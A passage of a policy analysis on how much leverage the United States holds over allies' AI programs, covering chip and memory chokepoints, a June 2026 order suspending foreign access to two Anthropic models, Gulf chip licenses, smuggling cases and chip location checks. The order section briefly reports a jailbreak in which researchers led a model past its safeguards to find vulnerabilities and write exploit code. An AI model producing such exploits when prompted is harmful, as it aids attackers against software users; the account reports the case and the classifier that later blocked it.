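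If the United States withheld 29,000 chips from one customer, South Korea could respond by requiring export permits for high-bandwidth memory and issuing them slowly. This would delay a part used in nearly every advanced AI chip, including the B200, which needs eight stacks of it. Most advanced AI chips end up in American data centers, and Micron could not quickly replace the Korean supply. American developers would have to wait for new computers while their Chinese competitors, who already work around American export controls, carried on.

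The threat over the Kori-II reactor in 1975 carried no such risk. If Washington had refused the loan, an American company might have lost a reactor sale to the French. South Korea had no way to stop reactors from being built in the United States.

A Korean memory embargo would also do enormous damage to South Korea. Chips made up about a quarter of its exports in 2025, and its memory factories use American equipment that Washington could withhold in response. Seoul would be reluctant to start such a fight over one AI project. But Washington would also be reluctant to have one, and Seoul's leverage would work if it made Washington settle for less than it wanted.

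In 2025 the United States backed down in a comparable exchange with China. That April, China extended its export controls on rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets and electronics. Portulans Institute's *Programmable Sovereignty* cites these controls as an example of a supplier using dependence as leverage. In May, Washington stopped American companies from selling chip design software to China. It lifted the ban in early July as part of a truce in which China agreed to resume rare earth exports. South Korea has far more to lose from such a fight than China, which is a rival and expects them, but the episode shows that an American government will give up a technology restriction when its own manufacturers run short of parts.

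Pressure between Washington and Korean companies has so far been milder. SK Hynix is considering a $45 billion investment in New York and wants to finance part of it by increasing production at its flash memory plant in Dalian, China. That requires permission from the US Commerce Department to install American equipment, which the department has been reluctant to give. In *US chip strategy can't succeed without South Korea*, James Jungbok Lee (2026) describes the dispute and argues that American policy has burdened the companies whose investment it seeks. The Chinese state newspaper Global Times has urged Korean chipmakers to resist. Both sides have leverage, since Washington can block the Dalian expansion and SK Hynix can decline to build the plant Washington wants in the United States. A dispute over an AI project would add to existing grievances.

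Taiwan could do even more damage than South Korea by stopping exports, but it would find it harder to threaten to do so. China claims the island, and a Taiwanese government that crippled the American AI industry would be hurting the country it counts on in a war. American officials may still show restraint without any threat from Taipei, because they know how much harm a disruption at TSMC's factories would do.

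American companies would also object to a cutoff. On November 6, 2026, Nvidia paid about $1 billion for 4.13% of Naver. Sales to governments and national projects marketed as sovereign AI bring in roughly $30 billion, or 14% of Nvidia's revenue, according to *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* (Meinhardt, Pava and colleagues, 2026). If Washington cut off one ally, other governments might look harder for a supplier that Washington does not control.

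### How quickly each lever works

An American company can close a cloud account or block access to a model within minutes, so cutting off cloud access is the best way to stop a project that is already running, provided the project uses an American cloud. Most of the Korean government's chips are with Naver, Kakao and NHN, which are Korean companies, so a cutoff may not reach the project that Washington most wants to stop. Amazon could close one laboratory's account with little harm to anyone else, but suspending its whole Korean service would disrupt ordinary businesses across the country.

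Stopping chip deliveries would not disable the chips already delivered. If the government ran all 21,000 of its B200-equivalents in one place, it could still complete a training run on the scale of the 2025 frontier in about two months. The threat to stop deliveries becomes powerful over a longer period, because frontier developers have been increasing their training compute about fivefold each year. At that rate, an ally that could buy no new chips for two years would have about a twenty-fifth of the compute it needed to keep up.

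Control of chip supplies therefore gives good leverage over a country that wants to stay near the frontier, but little over a single project that is nearly finished. In the same way, pressure to give up nuclear weapons work succeeded with South Korea, which had not yet built its reprocessing plant, but failed with Pakistan, which had already made bomb cores.

Withholding memory chips would take effect once chipmakers had used up their stocks, probably within weeks or months. A ban on design software would take longer to work, since factories can keep making chips that are already designed. Military protection is slow to remove, but even a plan to remove it can alarm an ally, as President Carter's plan to withdraw troops, later abandoned, alarmed South Korea.

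### Substitutes for American supply

Chinese open-weight models are the easiest substitute. They trail the best American models by about three months, and nobody can remotely switch off a copy that runs on a Korean machine. Kan and colleagues point out two weaknesses. The first is that licenses are becoming more restrictive. Moonshot, for example, requires any business that earns more than $20 million a year from selling models as a service to negotiate a separate agreement before it offers Kimi K3. The second is that a company that publishes its weights this year may stop next year, leaving users with an aging model. A government in a dispute with Washington could tolerate restrictive licenses, at least for its own internal use, but the lack of new models would matter within a year or two.

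Chips are much harder to replace. The main alternatives to Nvidia's are AMD's processors, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium, all American. Two Korean companies, Rebellions and FuriosaAI, design accelerators, which are chips built to speed up AI calculations. Kan and colleagues judge both companies to be behind Nvidia and AMD in chips deployed, software maturity and how easily customers can buy their chips. Both have concentrated on chips for running models, which is easier than training them. Their chips could keep existing services going during a cutoff, but could not soon replace Nvidia's in a large training run.

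South Korea is more likely than most countries to close this gap, because it can make advanced processors at Samsung as well as the memory. It would still need American design software and foreign factory equipment. Taiwan has excellent chip designers and the best factories, but it also depends on foreign software and tools.

Chinese chips, of which Huawei's Ascend line is the best known, are a poor fallback for South Korea and Taiwan. Since December 2024, American rules have restricted sales of high-bandwidth memory to China, including memory made in South Korea, and this limits how many Ascend chips Huawei can make. In May 2025, the US Commerce Department warned that using Ascend chips could break American export rules. Taiwan put Huawei on its own list of restricted customers the following month. An ally that turned to Huawei to reduce Washington's leverage would also give Beijing leverage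 over it.

An ally can therefore replace an American model in days. Replacing an American cloud is harder but possible, especially in South Korea, where several local companies run their own clouds. An ally cannot replace American chips before a typical dispute would end. Chips are Washington's strongest economic lever, but they are also what it most depends on the two allies for.

### What "sovereign AI" products change

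Governments worried about these levers can buy products marketed as providing independence. In a Stanford review of the main offerings from Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, Amazon and OpenAI, along with those of smaller companies, Meinhardt and colleagues found that such products often "reconfigure, rather than eliminate" dependence.

Nvidia sells "AI factories", complete data centers with its chips, networking and software fitted together. Researchers found them in 25 countries. A buyer owns the machines and keeps its data at home, but its programmers write code for Nvidia's software and would have to rewrite much of that code to switch to AMD or Intel chips. OpenAI offers governments local versions of its models, which the buyers cannot inspect or retrain.

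The cloud companies sell services with different degrees of separation from the American provider. In the weakest version, the American company still runs the service but stores data locally and lets the customer hold the encryption keys. Microsoft and Amazon have promised European customers that they would challenge in court any order to suspend service. The Stanford group reads these promises as an admission that American law still applies to the service. In a stronger version, a local company operates the cloud with American technology, as the French company Thales does with Google's. The strongest version runs on isolated machines with no connection to the provider, although the researchers note doubts about how isolated some of these systems are.

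These differences affect how much leverage the United States keeps. Encryption can stop Microsoft from reading a customer's files but not from shutting off the service. An isolated cloud would probably keep running for some time after an American order to shut it down, because nobody in the United States could turn it off. Its owner would still need American parts and updates eventually. The products that best protect an ally from a cutoff also make that ally harder to monitor, because Americans can't observe an isolated cloud as easily.

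Local companies rarely avoid dependence on foreign suppliers. All the smaller firms in the Stanford review relied on foreign chips, factories, clouds or models. The researchers recommend open-weight models as a partial solution and advise governments to manage dependence rather than try to end it. Their institute has received money from Nvidia, Google, Microsoft and Amazon, and one of the researchers consults for Google. The funding gives little reason to doubt their main finding, because it is unflattering to these companies. The advice to accept some dependence is more convenient for the funders, but most countries seem to have no clear alternative.

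### The case for South Korea as a pivotal partner

Some analysts think Washington should treat South Korea's position as an asset to both countries. Sung-han Kim (2026), in *AI Moment for the U.S.-ROK Alliance*, calls South Korea a pivotal country that can put American inventions to practical use through its chips, advanced factories and digital networks. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, sees South Korea as able to help with semiconductors, AI, batteries and shipbuilding. Its *Invested Allies* (2026) warns that recent trade disputes may limit cooperation between the governments and recommends a larger role for private companies.

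The case is strong for hardware, because the United States cannot build AI data centers at their present pace without Korean memory. It is weaker as a claim about South Korea's independence. The Asia Business Daily's *CSIS on South Korea's AI Strategy* reports that a study by another Washington think tank, the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), found that South Korea has a powerful chip industry but would struggle to achieve AI sovereignty alone. CSIS also published Kim's essay. The two judgments are compatible, because a country can be indispensable in memory and still need foreign processors.

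American leverage may also be temporary. A June 2026 workshop held by the Carnegie Endowment and a Stanford program concluded that the American lead gives Washington a narrow and probably shrinking chance to shape how AI spreads, according to Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*. If so, Washington would do better to agree on rules with its allies now than to threaten them in a later dispute.

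Washington could also learn more through close cooperation than through threats. Kan and colleagues argue that a leading South Korean AI program would need to know Nvidia's plans early and work closely with its engineers. Those engineers would learn about the program in turn, since people who help install a large cluster learn its size and often its purpose. If Seoul came to expect a cutoff, it would have good reason to keep them away from its most sensitive projects.

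## The June 2026 order barring foreigners from two Anthropic models

In June 2026 the United States cut its allies off from two of the most capable American AI models for eighteen days. American officials sent the order to Anthropic, which made the models, because they were worried about hacking, not because they wanted to stop an ally's AI project. The episode still shows how quickly the United States can withdraw AI from its allies and how they respond.

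### The order and the reason for it

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which used the same underlying model, on June 9. Fable 5 was for the public and had safeguards that blocked requests likely to help hackers. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to members of Project Glasswing, an Anthropic program that let selected organizations use its models to find and fix security flaws.

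At 5:21 p.m. on June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring a license before any foreign national could use either model anywhere, including inside the United States. Even Anthropic's foreign employees needed one. The letter threatened criminal and civil penalties, News Times (2026) reported. Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). It could not check its users' nationality that quickly, so it switched both models off for everyone. Parts of the National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications for the US government, also lost access to Mythos 5, according to Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026). Anthropic's older models stayed available.

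The letter did not explain the danger. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that it understood officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), published at the end of the month, gave a fuller account. Amazon researchers had prompted Fable 5 to find several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic repeated the tests on weaker models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and found that they could do the same. The company had an interest in playing the problem down, but more than 80 cybersecurity executives also signed an open letter calling the threat overstated.

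Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department bureau in charge of export controls, gave the fullest public defense of the order. He told a House committee in July that it rested on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model", S&P Global (2026) reported. He would not say whether Amazon's chief executive had raised the alarm. He also said that such letters do not need formal approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary export licenses. The order could therefore cut off allies without formal approval from the State Department, which manages relations with them.

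### Whether using a model is an export

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, a private notice telling one company that it needs a license for a particular export. The letter cited two legal grounds, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The first is a 2018 law that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second is a regulation covering exports that might reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown found no precedent for using these grounds to require a license for every foreigner.

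American rules already treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country. But someone using Fable 5 receives answers and never gets the model's weights. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers it a stretch to call this a release of technology. The Commerce Department had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software was not an export, and Congress was considering a bill to let the department regulate such use.

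The essay suggests that the government would probably cite distillation, in which a developer asks someone else's model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic has accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. If enough answers can reveal how to build a similar model, selling answers starts to look like exporting technology. The essay replies that the rules allow foreigners in the United States to receive software in the form that computers run, even though a determined engineer can sometimes reconstruct the original code from it.

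An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on June 23, and the department lifted the controls a week later. The order's weak legal basis gives an ally little protection, because a company facing criminal penalties will probably obey before it contests the order, and a lawsuit can easily take longer than the cutoff.

### How allies regained access

Britain asked for an exemption and did not get one. The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026) reports that the White House told Downing Street there was "zero chance", but City AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban* traces the phrase to a single unnamed source in the Telegraph, so it may not have been an official reply.

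The European Union had spent weeks negotiating for access to Mythos. Anthropic offered it access in early June, but the order took that away days later, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). European officials then had to raise the matter with the White House, because Anthropic could no longer decide whether to grant access.

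A second letter, on June 26, allowed a list of approved organizations, all of them American, to use Mythos 5 again. The exemption covered their foreign employees, so a French engineer at one of these organizations could use the model before the French government could.

The department withdrew the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Mythos 5 took longer to reach allies because Anthropic was still consulting the government about foreign partners. The EU's cybersecurity agency began testing Mythos 5 only in September, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. By then Anthropic had released a newer version, which the agency did not have.

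### The terms on which the order ended

In his letter of June 30, Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had committed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on standards for current and future models, and report malicious activity. The department could restore the license requirement if Anthropic broke these commitments or circumstances changed. Spencer Fane points out that the letter set no criteria for doing so and gave no right to notice, a hearing or an appeal. According to Bove (2026), Lutnick said publicly that the government had worked to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests.

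Anthropic said it had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, which blocked the reported jailbreak more than 99% of the time but also stopped harmless programming work more often. It promised to give US agencies earlier access to its most capable models, provide staff and computing power for testing them, and send the government its reports on misuse before publishing them.

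Those reports could help Washington monitor its allies. If an allied government used an American model to build hacking tools and Anthropic noticed, American officials would probably hear about it. Anthropic also keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days to investigate jailbreaks. The published terms do not give the government routine access to that data, but a foreign laboratory that used Fable for secret work would still leave a month of records with an American company, much as South Korea's reactors would have left their suppliers with evidence of unusual fuel use. A careful laboratory would avoid this by running an open-weight model on its own machines.

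### Pax Silica

Many of the countries that lost access had recently joined an American partnership on AI supplies. The United States launched Pax Silica in December 2025 with Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. By August 2026, 25 parties had signed its declaration, according to ITIF (2026), a Washington technology policy institute. Signatories pledge to cooperate on minerals, energy, chips, manufacturing and AI infrastructure, and to rely less on vulnerable supply chains. In June, 35 countries signed a separate statement on AI that commits them to favor growth over strict regulation, according to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026).

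Six allies and partners had signed the Pax Silica declaration six months before the June order, but the order treated their citizens like all other foreigners. The EU signed on June 25, while its own access was still blocked. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) noted that Washington was asking Europeans to help secure its supply chains while keeping its best models from them. The European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) said that signing would contribute to European "tech sovereignty". That may be true for chips and minerals, where having more suppliers reduces the power of each one, but signing does not help a European agency that needs an American model.

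The Carnegie Endowment (2026) reports that some commentators have described Pax Silica as a "club" whose members could enforce chokepoints in the chip supply chain. After the June order, members had reason to ask whether Washington would use its own chokepoints against them. But the partnership is mainly about supply chains, and it would be surprising if joining had guaranteed access to a model that the US government considered dangerous.

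### What allies said and what they paid for

Allied politicians reacted strongly to the order. The European Commission said such measures must "not be discriminatory", according to The Decoder, and its digital chief, Henna Virkkunen, said Europe was an economic opportunity, not a security risk (Newman, 2026, *EU calls for cooperation on frontier AI*). French leaders wanted faster support for Mistral. The French AI and Digital Council, an official advisory body, warned in *Dependence Day?* (2026) that cutting off foreign customers was becoming normal practice. In India, a US partner but not a treaty ally, the debate included a proposed AI fund of $5 billion a year (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic's model shutdown just handed India's sovereign AI movement its strongest argument*).

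Experts disagreed about what to do. Some European researchers wanted a large joint investment in European AI, while others thought Europe could not catch up and should secure access through contracts and trade policy. A British analysis described by the University of Surrey recommends guarantees between governments instead of commercial contracts. Such guarantees seem a better way to secure access than contracts, because Anthropic could not have honored a contract with a British customer on June 12 without breaking an American order.

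There is much less evidence that the order changed anyone's spending. The European Commission published the EU's main plan for reducing its dependence, the Tech Sovereignty Package, on June 3, nine days before the order, as DigiconAsia notes. The package includes new support for chipmaking and a four-level system for rating how independent cloud services are. Many of its measures will take effect only after President Trump leaves office, according to the German Marshall Fund's *Europe Tackles Tech Sovereignty*. The Indian fund was only a proposal. South Korea's data center program, announced in July, will make the country more dependent on the United States.

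Law firms suggested cheaper ways for companies to protect themselves. Spencer Fane advised customers to make suppliers prove that they could switch to another model, and to agree in advance on who pays if a government order interrupts service. Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, told clients to find every internal system that might call the banned models. Such advice may already have changed contracts, but companies rarely publish them.

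### How strong the lever proved to be

The June order needed only one official's signature, and within hours it had made two Anthropic models unavailable worldwide. Anthropic accepted closer government involvement to get them back. In 1975, by contrast, American officials spent months lining up support from Canada, France and Congress before they could press South Korea effectively.

Washington has also kept its influence over the developers. In late June, at the government's request, OpenAI limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners. Kessler told Congress in July that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they ignored the voluntary testing process that Trump had set up on June 2. Also in July, *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) reported that the White House was deciding which organizations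 could use new models, though an official denied that the White House approved releases.

The effects reached Britain in September, when its AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models for dangerous abilities, did not get Mythos 5.1 before release. This was apparently the first time a developer had withheld a major model from it. The White House then asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the institute until American agencies had tested them. An official explained, "Because they're American companies" (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). Only weeks earlier, the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release. This time a request was enough to prevent early access, and no ally could challenge it in court.

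All of this is evidence of Washington's power over American companies. It is weaker evidence of whether Washington could make an ally stop an AI project, because it asked the allies for nothing in June.

The cutoff was also mild. Fable 5 had been on sale for three days, too short a time for a foreign ministry or a hospital to come to depend on it, and users could go back to Claude Opus 4.8 or to OpenAI's models. Losing every American model for a year would hurt an ally far more and push it toward Chinese open-weight models.

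The order was also clumsy, because it affected everyone, including American customers and an American intelligence agency. Closing a single allied laboratory's accounts would avoid that problem.

### Whether allies are trying to escape

Critics immediately warned that the order would drive customers away. Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) summarized the order's message to other countries as "Don't build your future on U.S. AI." Critics argue that each cutoff weakens U.S. leverage by persuading more governments to pay for an alternative.

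So far, allies have mostly asked for more American AI. The EU kept negotiating until its cybersecurity agency got Mythos 5. Omran Sharaf, an assistant foreign minister of the United Arab Emirates, told Axios that trusted partners should be "included in the process", so that governments would apply similar standards instead of having controls imposed on them. A.J. Bhadelia of the Canadian developer Cohere said governments were deciding to work with the American system where they could and "build around what we can't". Cohere has a commercial interest in this view because it sells an alternative to American models, but the description fits the EU, which published its sovereignty package and signed Pax Silica in the same month.

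Six months is too short to settle the question, because data centers and chip factories take years to build. A government that decided in June to stop relying on American AI would have little to show by December. The first signs would probably be steps like a ministry keeping a Chinese or French open-weight model ready as a backup, which costs little and needs no announcement. If this becomes common, threats to withhold models will be less effective, and Washington will lose whatever it might have learned from the records of American AI companies.

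The June 2026 order gives allies a reason to depend less on American models, because they had no other way to protect themselves. No ally had done anything to cause the cutoff, so none could have prevented it by behaving differently. In 1975, by contrast, South Korea could keep its reactor loan by giving up the French reprocessing plant.

Clear conditions for access would give allies another option. At its June summit, the G7 group of rich democracies discussed a "trusted partners" scheme for access to the most advanced AI. If membership required allies to disclose their own large AI projects, for example, Washington would learn more about those projects, and allies would risk losing access by hiding them. Chatham House warns that such a scheme would increase fears of a gap in AI capability and cybersecurity between members and other countries. Membership would also be worth little if the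 Commerce Department could still suspend access by private letter.

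## Chip exports to the Gulf and chips smuggled through friendly countries

The United States has sold AI chips to buyers in the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia in exchange for promises, and a government agency is supposed to check that the buyers keep them. No other current arrangement comes as close to monitoring an AI program through its supplies. The allies that lost access to American models under the June order had made no promises about those models. The two Gulf countries are security partners that buy American weapons, but no treaty obliges the United States to defend them. In November 2025 President Trump made Saudi Arabia a "major non-NATO ally", a status that makes arms purchases easier but carries no promise of protection.

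### What the Gulf companies promised

G42 is an Abu Dhabi AI company whose Chinese equipment and partners once worried American officials. Varma's *G42 gets US approval for advanced AI chip exports* reports that Microsoft said in 2024 it would invest $1.5 billion in the company. Microsoft's president joined G42's board, and the two companies signed an "Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement" drafted in consultation with both governments. They promised to protect the technology and to obey American trade law. G42 had already said it was phasing out Chinese hardware. The agreement is not public. Despite its name, it was between two companies, so much of the daily supervision fell to Microsoft, a supplier with a large stake in its customer's success.

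The governments became more directly involved in 2025. When Trump visited in May, the United States and the Emirates announced an AI partnership and plans for a five-gigawatt data center campus in Abu Dhabi. The White House said the Emirates would bring their national security rules closer to American ones and guard against the diversion of American technology. Saudi Arabia signed its own AI partnership in November.

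On November 19, the US Commerce Department licensed G42 and the Saudi company Humain to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. The department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* made the approvals conditional on "rigorous security and reporting requirements". The department said its Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls, would monitor compliance "on an ongoing basis", as quoted in MENA Startup Digest's *G42 and HUMAIN Secure US Approval for Advanced Nvidia AI Chips*.

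An outsider can therefore tell who checks compliance, but not what the companies report, how often they report, or whether American inspectors may enter the buildings. The Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (January 2026) called the conditions a vague mandate and asked Washington to publish them.

The official statements also leave open whether the conditions cover what the companies do with the chips. "Diversion" means moving goods to a buyer or country that the license does not allow, so a promise to prevent it concerns who holds the chips. The unpublished terms may also contain a rule about use, such as a ban on G42 training a model for military hacking. Such a rule would be useful because 35,000 of these chips, equivalent to roughly 80,000 H100s, could complete a training run on the scale of the 2025 frontier in about five weeks without leaving their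 approved location.

The licenses give Washington continuing leverage. Humain has announced plans to acquire 600,000 Nvidia chips, about seventeen times its first allowance, in a project with the American developer xAI. It will presumably need further approvals, so it has good reason to keep the Commerce Department satisfied.

### Dummy servers in a warehouse

Southeast Asia offers better evidence than the Gulf on how well the United States can track chips, because smugglers there have tried to evade American export controls. Since October 2022, these controls have required licenses for sales of the most advanced AI chips to China. Smugglers get around the requirement by ordering through companies in countries where sales are easier.

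In March 2026 federal prosecutors charged three men connected with Super Micro, a California company that builds servers around Nvidia's chips. The Justice Department's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* sets out the allegations. A Southeast Asian company ordered servers as if for its own use. Super Micro assembled many of them in the United States and shipped them to the buyer through its facilities in Taiwan. A logistics company then repacked the servers in unmarked boxes and sent them to China. The buyer ordered about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025, and at least $510 million worth went to China within a few weeks in April and May 2025.

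In August 2025 Super Micro's auditors came to count the servers. According to the prosecutors, the conspirators had set up thousands of nonworking replicas where the buyer was supposedly storing the real ones. They later prepared some of the same replicas for a Commerce Department inspection, and surveillance cameras recorded them removing serial-number stickers with a hair dryer and attaching them to the replicas.

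One of the three men pleaded guilty in October 2026. Super Micro's co-founder, Yih-Shyan Liaw, has pleaded not guilty, and the third man is a fugitive. The Justice Department credits the FBI and the Commerce Department with identifying the scheme. It mentions no informant and does not explain what first made investigators suspicious.

Grunewald (2026), in *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, cites reports that a Bangkok company called OBON received the servers. They would have needed more than 100 megawatts of data center capacity, and all of Thailand has only a few hundred. Comparing those figures might have exposed the scheme sooner, since Super Micro knew the size of the orders and could have asked where its customer planned to run the servers. Thailand is a US treaty ally, and a very large quantity of American hardware apparently passed through the country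 without anyone stopping it in time.

### Megaspeed's missing chips

Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, worth at least $4.6 billion, between 2023 and November 2025. The Commerce Department became suspicious through its own monitoring and opened an investigation in 2024, according to the *Joint Statement from Department of Commerce and Department of Justice* (2026). In May 2025 the department asked Nvidia for its sales records. The next month, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and American agents visited the company with Singaporean police and interviewed its chief executive, Alice Huang.

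BNN Bloomberg's *How Nvidia’s Jensen Huang got entangled* (2026) recounts that the New York Times made the investigation public in October 2025. Megaspeed had kept getting chips in the meantime. *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes imports that Bloomberg traced to the period after Nvidia says it cut the company off. Other sellers presumably supplied them. A patron that threatens to stop selling chips to an ally would face the same problem unless it also controlled the resellers.

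Nvidia audited Megaspeed in late 2025 at the US government's request. It found about 86,000 chips and could not find the other 50,000. Grunewald reports that Nvidia later visited more warehouses and said it had identified "substantially" all of the chips. Nvidia told officials it had visited eight data center operators, but two of them said they did not have Megaspeed's servers. Megaspeed denies smuggling.

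A supplier is an awkward choice of auditor because every missing chip reflects badly on its own sales. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has told Congress that he saw no evidence of diversion.

On December 8, federal prosecutors alleged otherwise when they charged Shuwei Shao, the head of a Chinese electronics company, with financing servers for Megaspeed and its customers and coordinating their shipment to China, according to The Straits Times' *US alleges Chinese CEO worked with S’pore-based Megaspeed to divert Nvidia technology* (2026). Prosecutors also allege in the indictment that he was a partner of Super Micro's Liaw in the $2.5 billion scheme. They have not charged Megaspeed. The first charge came about two years after the investigation began.

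Singapore's police had found no offense, but they warned Alice Huang and barred her from returning, and investigations continue, according to The Straits Times' *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026). Still, the police went with the American agents to Megaspeed, and Singapore had no obvious reason to protect the company. But if an allied government were hiding its own AI project, the Americans would need help from police controlled by that same government.

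Much of Megaspeed's business was legal. It installed servers in Southeast Asia and rented them remotely to Alibaba and other Chinese companies, which American rules generally allow if neither the chips' owner nor its parent company is headquartered in China. Grunewald estimates that smuggled and remotely rented chips together make up almost half of China's AI compute. An ally could also hide a project from Washington by renting chips abroad. If a Korean ministry rented a cluster in Malaysia through a private company, even a perfect count of the chips in South Korea would not include it.

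### Other ways cases come to light

Some other evidence came from public records and from hardware found in China. Chinese financing documents cited by Grunewald indicate that Moonshot rents banned Nvidia servers inside China from a drone distributor, whose supplier belongs to an online liquor seller. Moonshot disputes the documents. In late November 2026, the Taiwanese manufacturer Gigabyte said that a server with banned chips found in Shanghai had originally gone to Malaysia, according to TechSpot's *Gigabyte says server with banned Nvidia chips found in Shanghai was shipped* (2026). Manufacturers can trace a server to its first buyer only after someone has found it.

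Governments in the region have also stepped up their investigations of chip smuggling. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes* reports charges against a Chinese national over 917 smuggled servers. Singapore prosecutors accuse the head of Aperia, which was among the earliest companies in the region to become an official Nvidia cloud partner, of organizing chip smuggling. The executive has pleaded not guilty. That case involves about 10,000 H100s worth some $250 million.

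Grunewald writes that the usual warning sign is a little-known company ordering far more chips than its business seems to need. A supplier can notice this without an inside source, but it has a reason not to look closely, because suspicious orders are usually large.

### How many chips got through

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives the best current estimate of how much AI compute has been smuggled into China. Its middle figure is 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's AI compute. Epoch is 90% confident that the number lies between 290,000 and 1.6 million.

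The researchers estimated the number of smuggled chips from both ends of the trade. At the supply end, they added up public allegations of chips leaving legal channels, which totaled almost 300,000 H100-equivalents. They lowered this total to account for allegations that may be false and shipments that may never have reached China, then raised it to account for undetected smuggling, assuming that about a quarter of smuggling is detected. The median estimate was about 530,000.

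They based the estimate at the Chinese end on reporters' counts of dealers who sell banned chips. They multiplied a range for the number of dealers by a range for the chips each sells in a year, then added an allowance for buyers who bypass dealers. This gave about 700,000 chips. For both estimates, they ran the calculation many times with values drawn at random from the ranges, then averaged the two sets of results.

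The estimate at the supply end depends mostly on the assumed detection rate. If only a tenth of smuggled chips come to light, each known chip represents ten. Epoch considered rates from 10% to 80% and based its middle value partly on how often authorities detect tax evasion and corporate fraud, a sensible comparison that could easily be wrong. Later news gives reasons both to lower and to raise the estimate. Epoch treated the Super Micro and Megaspeed cases as separate, but the December indictment suggests they may overlap, in which case Epoch may have counted some chips twice. On the other hand, Grunewald cites a report, based on two people who know Alice Huang, that Chinese companies she dealt with moved about 240,000 banned chips into China. That is more than all the diversion cases on Epoch's list combined, though some of the 240,000 may also be Megaspeed's.

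Earlier estimates are similar. CNAS (2025) estimated that around 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. An analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk estimated 452,000 H100-equivalents through 2025. The agreement between these estimates is weaker evidence of their accuracy because they are not independent. The ChinaTalk estimate started from the CNAS figure, and Epoch borrowed part of the CNAS method.

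If Epoch's middle figure is right, more than half of the smuggled compute has never appeared in a public case. The estimated total is more than twenty times the number of chips that a frontier-scale training run needed in 2025, so an ally trying to hide one such run would need to get less than a twentieth of that total past American monitoring.

### Location checks

Congress is considering a bill, the Chip Security Act, that would require exporters to show where their chips are. The version the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026 would give the Commerce Department up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on advanced chips sent abroad. The department could choose from several mechanisms, including inspections at the buyer's site, attestations by companies and signals from the chips themselves.

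A location signal relies on the speed of light. A computer at a known place sends the chip a message, and the chip returns an answer signed with a secret key that no other chip has. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers in a millisecond. If the round trip from Singapore takes ten milliseconds or less, the chip is at most 1,000 kilometers away, so it is not in China. Slow networks can make a chip seem farther away than it is, but no one can make the signal travel faster. The method fails if someone extracts the key or disconnects the chip, although a chip that stops answering would be a reason to send an inspector.

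The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents American chipmakers, opposed the bill in March, calling its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Nvidia belongs to the association, but Nvidia representatives privately told Congressman Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the bill, "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster said they never put this in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

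The bill calls for "periodic" audits, but Rehman (2026) argues in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that inspections must be random or on very short notice, as in nuclear safeguards, so that the owner has no time to move hardware. Rehman has no legal training, but the Super Micro case supports the argument. Prosecutors say the men in that case had enough warning to relabel dummy servers before the Commerce Department arrived.

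As of early December 2026, the bill had not become law. Its supporters want to attach it to the annual defense bill. On December 3, Senate Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott signaled for the first time that he would back a group of chip measures, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). The committee text applies to chips that companies export, re-export or transfer within a foreign country, so it would do little about hardware already abroad that stays where it is.

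Location checks would help Washington count an ally's chips and would make it harder for a company in Bangkok to pass servers on to China. They would not reveal what an ally was doing with chips it was allowed to have, because a chip at a ministry in Seoul would pass the check whatever the ministry used it for.

### Rewards for informants

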